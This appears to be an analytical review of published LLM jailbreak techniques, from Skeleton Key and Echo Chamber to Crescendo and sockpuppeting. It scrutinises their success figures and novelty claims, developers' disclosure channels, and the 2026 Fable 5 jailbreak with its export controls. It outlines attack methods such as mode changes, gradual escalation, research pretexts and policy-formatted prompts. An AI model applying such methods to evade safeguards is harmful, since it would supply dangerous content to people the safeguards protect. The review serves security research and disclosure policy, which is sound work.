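| Misinformation, self-harm | About 80% |
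| Profanity, illegal activities | Above 40% |

The post is inconsistent about how many models and attempts these figures cover. Its summary lists five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its method section describes a test of two unnamed models with 200 attempts each, but also describes eight categories and two versions of the attack, with ten attempts per category for each version, which makes 160 attempts per model.

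Each category had 20 attempts per model. A rate of 90% over 20 independent attempts has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. These attempts were not independent, because they repeated only two versions.

NeuralTrust counted an attempt as a success if the model produced "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" without a refusal or warning. This is a looser standard than Unit 42's, which also required detail. NeuralTrust did not say who or what judged the answers. It admitted to "occasional false positives" among ambiguous or incomplete answers but did not count them. The only baseline is a screenshot of one refused request.

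The post's explanation of its results is also inconsistent. It calls sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography "the most tightly guarded categories", but attributes the lower success rates for profanity and illegal activities to stricter enforcement there. A NeuralTrust press release listed "illegal instructions" among the categories with success rates above 90%, although the post gives "above 40%" for illegal activities. SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* said the attack could trick many leading models into providing "almost anything".

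### NeuralTrust's second test

NeuralTrust later ran a better test, which *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers automated the attack and tried it on seven named models with 12 tasks from an established benchmark, after confirming that every model refused the plain requests. One LLM judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and a second check compared the answer with written descriptions of success and failure for that task. The researchers also reviewed the most successful attacks by hand.

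Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for "Do Anything Now". The paper gives only percentages, but all of them fit a single result per task, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
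| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 80 (45.0%) | 24 of 84 (28.6%) |

Four Echo Chamber results are evidently missing. Alobaid and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write the attacks and to judge them, and they mention that it sometimes refused to do either, which may be the reason. If the four were failures, Echo Chamber's success rate would be 42.9%, and its lead over Crescendo would be about equal to the margin of error of 14 percentage points. On the two GPT-5 models, Echo Chamber had four successes and Crescendo had five.

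The June figures imply an average of at least about 75% across the eight categories. The fall to 45% in the second test doesn't show that the first was wrong by that much, because the tasks and most of the models were different, and the second test left out some subjects on which the attack had done best, such as pornography. Stricter judging may also account for part of the fall. In the two categories named in both tests, the rate fell from above 90% to 55% for violence and from about 80% to 25% for misinformation.

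The second test is NeuralTrust's strongest evidence. It has a baseline, named models and two rival techniques for comparison, and the firm released the code and data. It shows a real effect on models from early 2025 and a much weaker one on the two small GPT-5 models.

### Jailbreaks announced within days of a launch

Between those two tests, NeuralTrust applied Echo Chamber to two models almost as soon as they came out:

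| | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time after launch | Two days | About one day |
| Technique | Echo Chamber with Crescendo | Echo Chamber with storytelling |
| Harmful requests reported | Three | One |
| Result | 67%, 50% and 30% | One "successful instance observed" |
| Number of attempts | Not given | Not given |

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, reports manual tests through xAI's programming interface, with no system prompt, so they say little about a finished product built on the model. The success rates of 67% and 50% could come from as few as three attempts and two, while 30% requires at least ten. Echo Chamber also needed help. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* quotes NeuralTrust's admission that on the first request it "wasn't sufficient on its own", and that Crescendo supplied the rest.

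The GPT-5 announcement rested on less evidence. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, chose one request "to validate feasibility" and called the results qualitative. That is a fair description of a test showing that a jailbreak is possible, but Techzine titled its article *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours*. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) covered Jordà's result alongside a report from a second security firm, SPLX, which had called GPT-5 without a system prompt "nearly unusable for enterprise".

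The OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards also lists both announcements, as *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) and *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). The GPT-5 entry's AI-generated summary describes the jailbreak as "highlighting vulnerabilities in advanced AI safety mechanisms". The entry is based on the one success that Jordà observed.

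A quick test has some value because companies start using a new model within days, and it can show them that a known technique still works. But readers can infer little about the model's safeguards from the speed of the announcement, because NeuralTrust already had the technique and needed only one success. The headline could be the same whether the model resisted 95% of attempts or none.

NeuralTrust has since expanded its Grok 4 post. In the version updated in October 2026, it cites its own data for the doubtful claim that multi-turn attacks succeed in "92.78% of enterprise test environments". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 92.78% is the highest multi-turn success rate in an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, measured on Mistral Large-2. A match to two decimal places is unlikely to be a coincidence. If NeuralTrust took the number from Cisco, it presented one model's result, the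 highest of the eight, as a general rate for businesses.

### Were the techniques universal?

A jailbreak can work on many models without being universal in Anthropic's sense or HiddenLayer's own, as Echo Chamber's later results show. It had some success on all seven models, but it failed every misinformation task recorded for the four OpenAI models, and it failed one hacking task on all seven.

Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, defines "universal" more strictly. His team tests safeguards with leading developers, and he reserves the term for jailbreaks that get past those safeguards and consistently supply accurate information, so that a user can carry out a harmful process over many interactions. He contrasts this with a model that "said something toxic" once. Neither security firm tested whether its jailbreak supplied accurate information consistently. The summary of Davies's talk reports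 a 100% success rate for universal jailbreaks in his sense across leading models, but adds that better safeguards have made the attacks much harder.

Whether a test needs the product's filters running depends on what the firm claims. HiddenLayer argued that its technique exposed a flaw in how developers train models, and a test without filters is enough to support that. It also claimed that anyone could now get dangerous instructions, which is a claim about products and has to be tested with the filters on. Apart from Copilot, a finished product, HiddenLayer's list mostly names models, and the firm does not say in its post what protection each one had. The evidence therefore supports the first claim much better than the second.

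NeuralTrust has slightly more evidence on products. Alobaid and colleagues manually tried three harmful requests on public chat services and models from five developers, which they believed had guardrails. They succeeded in 14 of 15 combinations and attributed the one failure, on GPT-4.1, to moderation. They allowed up to four attempts per combination and usually edited and resubmitted any message the model refused. The success rate therefore reflects what a patient expert can do on three subjects.

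### Developers' responses and the models of 2026

No developer seems to have replied publicly to either disclosure or announced a specific fix. HiddenLayer's post doesn't mention warning any of the eight companies before publishing a working template. According to TechRepublic's *AI Security Turning Point*, NeuralTrust's chief operating officer said the firm had notified Google and OpenAI. Alobaid and colleagues also write that they notified the affected developers before releasing their paper. OpenAI could have had at most a day's warning about the GPT-5 result.

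HiddenLayer predicted that developers would find Policy Puppetry "extremely difficult" to fix, because retraining a model against one trick tends to open the way to another. It then recommended its own monitoring product. The low success rates on gpt-oss suggest that a developer can at least make a model resist the published text, but they don't establish whether OpenAI trained against that text specifically or improved the model's refusals in general.

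There appears to be no published test of either technique on a model released in 2026. Chen and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Opus 4.8, but only with their own attacks. The nearest evidence for Echo Chamber is Cisco's work on multi-turn attacks in general, in which Conley and Chang found success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 commercial models. The highest rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on lowered it by 44.83 percentage points. Multi-turn attacks still get past the safeguards of some recent models, but the range is too wide to predict how well Echo Chamber would work on any one of them.

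## Whether the techniques were new

Microsoft called Skeleton Key a "new type" of jailbreak. Unit 42 called Bad Likert Judge "novel", and HiddenLayer used the same word for Policy Puppetry, as did NeuralTrust for Echo Chamber. Unit 42 claimed less for Deceptive Delight, which it described as "much simpler" than earlier multi-turn attacks. Most of the ideas behind the five techniques were already public, and some had appeared within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

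"New" can mean that nobody had used the idea before, that the technique is a simpler or cheaper form of a known idea, or that its publisher measured a known weakness in a way nobody else had. A technique can be new in one of these senses and old in the others:

| Technique | New idea | Simpler form | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | Only the added warning | Simpler than Crescendo, not than older tricks | Little: a list of models without rates |
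| Deceptive Delight | No | Yes, though its claim to need fewer messages is untested | Yes |
| Bad Likert Judge | Partly: the grading scale | Not claimed | Yes |
| Policy Puppetry | No: a combination of known ideas | Yes: one text for many models | Little: a list of models without rates |
| Echo Chamber | Mostly not | Claimed but not measured | Yes, mainly in its second test |

### Skeleton Key and the tricks of December 2022

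ChatGPT's first users soon found they could talk it into following different rules. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a blog post written within a week of the launch, describes "mode changes", which tell the model to switch to a less restricted mode. By 5 December 2022 a short version had stopped working, but a longer one called "Filter Improvement Mode" still worked. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the longer version as a mode in which the AI ignores its usual restrictions. "Do Anything Now" similarly gave the chatbot a character to play. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* explained that the character followed different rules from OpenAI's.

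Microsoft's technique differs only in asking the model to add to its rules instead of replacing them, so that the model attaches a warning to harmful answers. Earlier jailbreaks tended to suppress such warnings. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published four months before Skeleton Key, includes a method that forbids the model to add disclaimers. The warning is therefore the most original part of Skeleton Key. Microsoft called the technique a "newly discovered type" but, in the same post, placed it in an existing class of attack, "Explicit: forced instruction-following".

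Microsoft also contrasted Skeleton Key with Crescendo, an earlier jailbreak by its own researchers, because a user of Skeleton Key can ask for harmful material directly. This makes it simpler than Crescendo, but users of "Do Anything Now" could already do the same. Skeleton Key's advantage over the older tricks may have been that it still worked on the models of 2024, after developers had trained them to resist well-known jailbreaks. Microsoft could have shown this by trying an older trick on the same seven models, but it did not report doing so.

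### Deceptive Delight and three earlier attacks

Unit 42's discussion of related work names two earlier attacks, Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack, but doesn't mention an academic paper that had used distraction seven months earlier.

*Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes DAP, a method that hides a harmful request inside a complicated and unrelated task. The idea came from research showing that irrelevant text makes language models worse at maths problems. Xiao and colleagues believed they were the first to use distraction to generate jailbreaks automatically. On a set of 50 harmful requests, their best template succeeded 66.7% of the time on a version of GPT-3.5 and 38% of the time on GPT-4.

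They also tested the method without the distraction, a kind of experiment missing from Unit 42's post. In this smaller test, removing the distraction cut the success rate on Llama 2 from 34% to 2%, or from 17 requests to one, but left the rate on GPT-3.5 at 34%. Removing the method's other main ingredient, which steers the answer back to the harmful subject, made no real difference on Llama 2 but cut the rate on GPT-3.5 to 8%. Distraction thus seems to matter a great deal on some models and hardly at all on others, which is a reason to doubt that it explains Deceptive Delight's results on all eight of Unit 42's models.

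DAP and Deceptive Delight share an idea but differ in form. DAP fits in one message, but finding a good template took up to 2,500 queries to the target model. Deceptive Delight needs two or three messages and no search, so anyone can write it by hand. Unit 42's claim to simplicity is therefore strongest in comparison with DAP, but Unit 42 did not mention the DAP paper.

Crescendo is a closer match in form. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* as a conversation that starts with a harmless question and then builds on the model's own replies. They tried it by hand on seven chat systems with ten tasks each, allowing up to four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those 69, a filter caught the answer after the model had written it.

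Unit 42 claimed that Deceptive Delight reaches the same goal in "significantly fewer conversational turns" than other multi-turn techniques, but gave no turn counts for those techniques. In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues include an attack on Gemini Ultra with only three user messages, as many as Deceptive Delight uses when it is most effective. They also mention an earlier collection of two-turn jailbreaks. Deceptive Delight may well be shorter on average, since researchers who automate Crescendo often allow it eight or ten turns, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

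Unit 42 later weakened its own case that Deceptive Delight was a new idea. Its post on Bad Likert Judge gave both Deceptive Delight and Crescendo as examples of the same method, in which an attacker distracts a model with harmless material.

The Context Fusion Attack, published two months before Deceptive Delight, also hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking context. *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes building a scenario around the request and replacing its most obviously harmful words. In a manual test on the web version of GPT-4, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the best of three rivals. Its lead was less clear in other tests. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a rival led by 78% to 71% under one pair of automatic judges, while the new attack led by 68% to 56% under another pair.

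Deceptive Delight mainly contributed a simple form of these ideas and a large test that averaged over every version of the attack, whereas DAP's published rates describe its best one or best five templates. A later independent study by Mustafa and colleagues gave some evidence that the simple form works well, since the best version of their similar attack succeeded far more often than Crescendo.

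### Bad Likert Judge and the pretext of evaluation

Pretending to study harmful text in order to obtain it is a technique about as old as ChatGPT. *Classifying ChatGPT Exploits*, a blog post dated 14 December 2022, lists posing as a researcher who wants to see bad responses. "Filter Improvement Mode", as its name suggests, used a similar pretext, since improving a filter requires examples of what it should block.

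Researchers had also described the more general trick of putting a harmful request inside another task. *WildTeaming at Scale*, a June 2024 study that collected tactics from real users, has a category for requests folded into "another nested task". DAP had done something similar in March.

None of these precursors involves asking a model to grade harmfulness on a scale and then write examples of the grades. That part of Bad Likert Judge has no obvious precedent, so the word "novel" in Unit 42's title is partly justified. Unit 42 did not say how much of the technique it considered new. Its post discusses Crescendo, Deceptive Delight and an attack that fills the model's input with many examples, but it does not discuss any of the earlier attacks that used research as a pretext.

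Unit 42 did not test whether the new part matters. The Likert scale might be what makes the technique work, or many other pretexts might work equally well. The firm's detailed results by model and category, and its test of content filters, are easier to defend as contributions than its theory about grading.

### Policy Puppetry and Echo Chamber

HiddenLayer described Policy Puppetry both as a "novel prompt attack technique" and as a "novel combination" of its policy technique with role play. The second description is more accurate. The company calls role play "well-known", and the universal version of its attack also uses text encodings. *Classifying ChatGPT Exploits* lists role play and text encodings, along with writing a request in a code-like format. The StrongREJECT catalogue includes a method that presents harmful questions and answers as a data file. HiddenLayer's addition was to make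 the structured text look like a policy that the model had to follow.

HiddenLayer claimed more broadly that earlier jailbreaks were "not universal" and "almost never transferable", which understates previous work. Zou and colleagues had published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in 2023. Their method needed access to a model's internal workings and produced text that was hard to read, so HiddenLayer's short, readable template was a real simplification. But Xiao and colleagues had also described handwritten jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now" as transferable, and had designed their own templates to work with any harmful request. HiddenLayer could still fairly claim breadth, since it reported that one text worked unchanged on 18 recent models.

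Echo Chamber closely resembles Crescendo. A NeuralTrust representative told The Hacker News (*Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs*, 2025) that the main difference was that Crescendo steers the conversation, while Echo Chamber plants hints and lets the model fill in the gaps. This is a difference of emphasis, because Russinovich and colleagues had already said that Crescendo was distinctive for relying on the model's own output. The basic idea is older than both names. The December 2022 list has a category called "Boiling the Frog" for conversations that begin harmlessly and get worse.

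NeuralTrust's researchers acknowledged this earlier work more openly in their later paper. Alobaid and colleagues compare parts of their method to two other multi-turn attacks, Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. They still claim a "distinct niche" for Echo Chamber because it exploits a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, but they attribute the same mechanism to Foot-in-the-Door. Their table of earlier attacks dates Crescendo to 2025, although its first version appeared in April 2024.

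### Which attacks were compared with earlier ones

A comparison with plain requests shows that a jailbreak has some effect, much as a trial against a placebo shows that a drug does something. Finding out whether it improves on earlier jailbreaks requires testing them on the same models and requests, with the same judge. The academic papers did at least compare their attacks with earlier ones, though not always under equal conditions. The original disclosures from security firms included no such comparison:

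| Technique | First published | Measured comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DAP | March 2024 | Plain requests and four other attacks |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | Four other attacks, in a later version of the paper |
| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | None |
| Context Fusion Attack | August 2024 | Plain requests and three other attacks |
| Deceptive Delight | October 2024 | Plain requests |
| Bad Likert Judge | December 2024 | Plain requests |
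| Policy Puppetry | April 2025 | None |
| Echo Chamber | June 2025 | None at first; Crescendo and "Do Anything Now" in the later paper |

Neither of Unit 42's original posts could therefore show an improvement over existing attacks. Unit 42 did compare Bad Likert Judge with Crescendo in its study of consumer products, and the two performed about equally well.

NeuralTrust's first post similarly claimed that Echo Chamber could succeed in as few as three turns, "significantly outperforming" many techniques that need ten or more, but NeuralTrust tested none of those techniques. The later paper supports the narrower claim that Echo Chamber did better than Crescendo overall, although Crescendo was ahead on fraud and manipulation, by 66.7% to 50%.

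Comparisons in academic papers are not neutral either, because researchers choose which methods to compare and usually want their own to do best. Russinovich and colleagues report that an automated version of Crescendo outperformed four other attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Xiao and colleagues compared DAP with four other attacks but ran only one of them, taking the figures for the other three from earlier papers, which had judged success differently. Sun and colleagues compared their method with three other attacks but tested one of these on only a fifth of the requests. They left out Crescendo, although they describe it in their review of earlier work.

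Alobaid and colleagues cite one study that compressed many multi-turn attacks into a single message, and another which argues that some may work mainly because they make repeated attempts. If that is right, the number of attempts may explain more of a named technique's success than the story that distinguishes it from others.

### A firm that credited academic authors

A security firm can publish useful results without claiming a new technique. In 2026 the academic researchers Dotsinski and Eustratiadis introduced "sockpuppeting", which exploits a programming feature that lets a customer write the beginning of a model's answer. Kien Do, of the security firm Trend Micro, then tested it on commercial and open models. His article credits the two researchers with the technique and its name, reports their success rates and lists five related works, including one from 2023.

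Do also named the models and gave the number of successes on each. Among the models that accepted the attacker's opening words, success rates ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o mini (two of 420 attempts) to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash (66 of 420). The services hosting three other models rejected such requests, so the attack never reached those models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had reported rates as high as 95% on a small open model. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and Do averaged over 14 variants, while the 95% is a best result.

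The test has its own flaws, including the lack of a baseline of plain requests. The article reports testing 11 models but gives results for only ten. Its count of 420 attempts per model also appears wrong, since 14 variants with 30 prompts for each of two goals would make 840. The article credits earlier work but also promotes Trend Micro's scanning product. Still, it makes clear that Trend Micro contributed new variants, new measurements and the practical finding that a service can block the attack by rejecting one kind of request.

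### The value of a known idea in a usable form

Simple, reproducible jailbreaks are useful to defenders even when the ideas are old. A developer can test every new model in the same way with a packaged attack, but not with a blog post that only mentions gradual escalation. Packaging is especially useful for multi-turn attacks because, as Russinovich and colleagues point out, each message depends on the model's previous reply, so testers cannot rely on a fixed list of messages. They released a tool that automates Crescendo and proposed that developers use it for testing and training.

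Other researchers have since used PyRIT's automated version of Crescendo. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Microsoft researchers ran it against a model protected by "circuit breakers", a defence that acts on the model's internal processing. The defence had reduced the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8% in earlier tests. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, as scored by an LLM judge. Gradual escalation was an old idea by then, but the test revealed a weakness that the single-turn tests had not. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how adversarial conversations develop, used the same automated attack.

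Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that new jailbreaks are turning into a competition instead of helping people understand the security of language models. He advises researchers to avoid working on them unless they have a very good reason. He also notes the objection that people are poor judges of their own work's impact.

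Rando's criticism and the defenders' case are compatible. The circuit-breaker result was valuable because it showed that a promising defence did not extend to conversations, and the researchers did not need a new jailbreak to show this. By the same standard, Unit 42's test of Bad Likert Judge with content filters was more useful than another demonstration that unfiltered models can fail. The test would have been just as useful if Unit 42 had used Crescendo instead.

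## How developers receive, fix and rate reported jailbreaks

In its posts on Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 said it had shared its findings with other security companies but did not mention sharing them with the models' developers. No developer seems to have replied publicly to either post, and since Unit 42 had not named its targets, none had an obvious reason to. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak that had not been given a name led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off for all users. Anthropic then began working with other companies to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Unit 42's demonstrations against DeepSeek would probably receive the lowest rating on that scale.

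### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the reporting channels of the leading developers in August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for jailbreaks:

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same subjects | Accepted applicants only, with a secrecy agreement |
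| Anthropic | Programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no secrecy agreement and no payment |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of a reply or a fix |

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for finding flaws. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's programme covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's bars participants from discussing even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless it gives express consent. A security firm that accepted either company's terms would need permission to publish a named disclosure.

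Security firms have published average success rates across several companies' models, which also don't fit the formats of Anthropic's bounties. An early programme, invite-only at first, counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later one, which targeted filters that the company had not yet released.

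Google considers disclosure programmes unsuited to jailbreaks and excludes jailbreaks from its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options inside Google's product. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but cannot describe the method that produced it or track the complaint. Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it worked on requests about chemical weapons, and received only an automated response.

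Anthropic's newer cybersecurity programme is much closer to the coordinated disclosure that software companies practise. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the programme covers only one subject and one model, so a firm that developed another Bad Likert Judge today would still have no suitable channel for its results on hate speech, harassment or self-harm.

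Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models are harder to report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws in general, asks researchers to report separately to each affected organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that it is unclear whether the bounty agreements allow researchers to do that with a jailbreak.

Two other arrangements could spread the information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, announced an agreement in March 2025 for its members to share safety information. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

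### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. They object to secrecy agreements that never expire, because governments and other developers may not learn of a jailbreak, and the public cannot see how serious the problem is or how quickly developers respond. Developers also grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, even though a serious finding reflects badly on them. Researchers who stay outside the programmes take a legal risk, since trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies.

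Long secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Developers usually block a jailbreak only in part, so a published method may help attackers find a variant that still works. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This shows how long a published jailbreak can remain useful to attackers. It also supports the critics, because DeepSeek had not blocked the jailbreak even though it was already public.

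Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep their exact prompts and the model's harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. Both writers have a stake in the question, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments.

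They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for later lawsuits, but the support for this is thin. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, and OpenAI for a time backed a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. This shows concern about liability, but not that any developer ignored a report because of it.

A test by FAR.AI offers weak evidence that developers with open channels for reporting jailbreaks also have stronger safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The two models that withstood it came from the two developers with jailbreak bounties. But four models are too few to establish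 a link, and a developer that spends heavily on safeguards may simply be more willing to pay for reports.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong cybersecurity filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

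Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House learned of the finding, partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, barring all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

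US officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. The officials described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow. CNAS wrote that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it applies to almost any jailbreak of any model, so it cannot explain why this one needed an emergency order.

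An earlier case makes the response look inconsistent. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This jailbreak was apparently broader than Amazon's, but no export controls followed. Officials may have worried more about Fable 5 because its underlying model was better at hacking. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some restrictions on exporting AI, suggested a political motive instead, citing the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic. Kahn also cited an Axios report in which an unnamed source said Anthropic had made the dispute worse by consulting an expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

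That expert was Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

### Whether it was a jailbreak

Moussouris argued that Amazon had not bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work, since programmers constantly need to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work. She predicted that any attempt to block such work would make the model less useful to defenders.

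Her argument about harm is stronger than her argument about whether the finding counts as a jailbreak. She herself says Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request, so a safeguard was evidently meant to stop something close to what they eventually obtained. Getting past that safeguard is a jailbreak under the usual definition, even if the result is harmless. Anthropic classed the finding as a minor jailbreak.

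The dispute was therefore about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but two weeks earlier about 100 outside security professionals had signed an open letter arguing that other models could do similar work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, however, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report.

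According to Moussouris, the researchers tested the method on published code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Other models could find those flaws, so the test could not show whether the method would also have exposed the rare vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic was right that the report did not demonstrate any such capability, but ruling it out would have required running the method on harder code, and Anthropic's account does not describe such an experiment.

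### The fix and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government for two weeks on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. In a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

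Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, it said, the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It did not say how many attempts the figure was based on or whether they included variants of the technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

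The classifier's benefit is less clear than the 99% figure suggests. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same help from the older model. The classifier therefore matters mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, and nobody has publicly shown that it would.

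The increase in false alarms is clearer, though Anthropic has not published a figure for it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris took the false alarms as confirmation of her warning. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must now do defensive work with a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign models that export controls do not reach. She had also written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". If the 99% figure holds for variants, it counts against that claim, but she did predict the extra false alarms.

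### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early version at the start of July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

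Anthropic bases the rating on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools and information that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
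- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one receives the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

Raters start with capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0. Otherwise they add the scores for all four axes and convert the total into a level. They may then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

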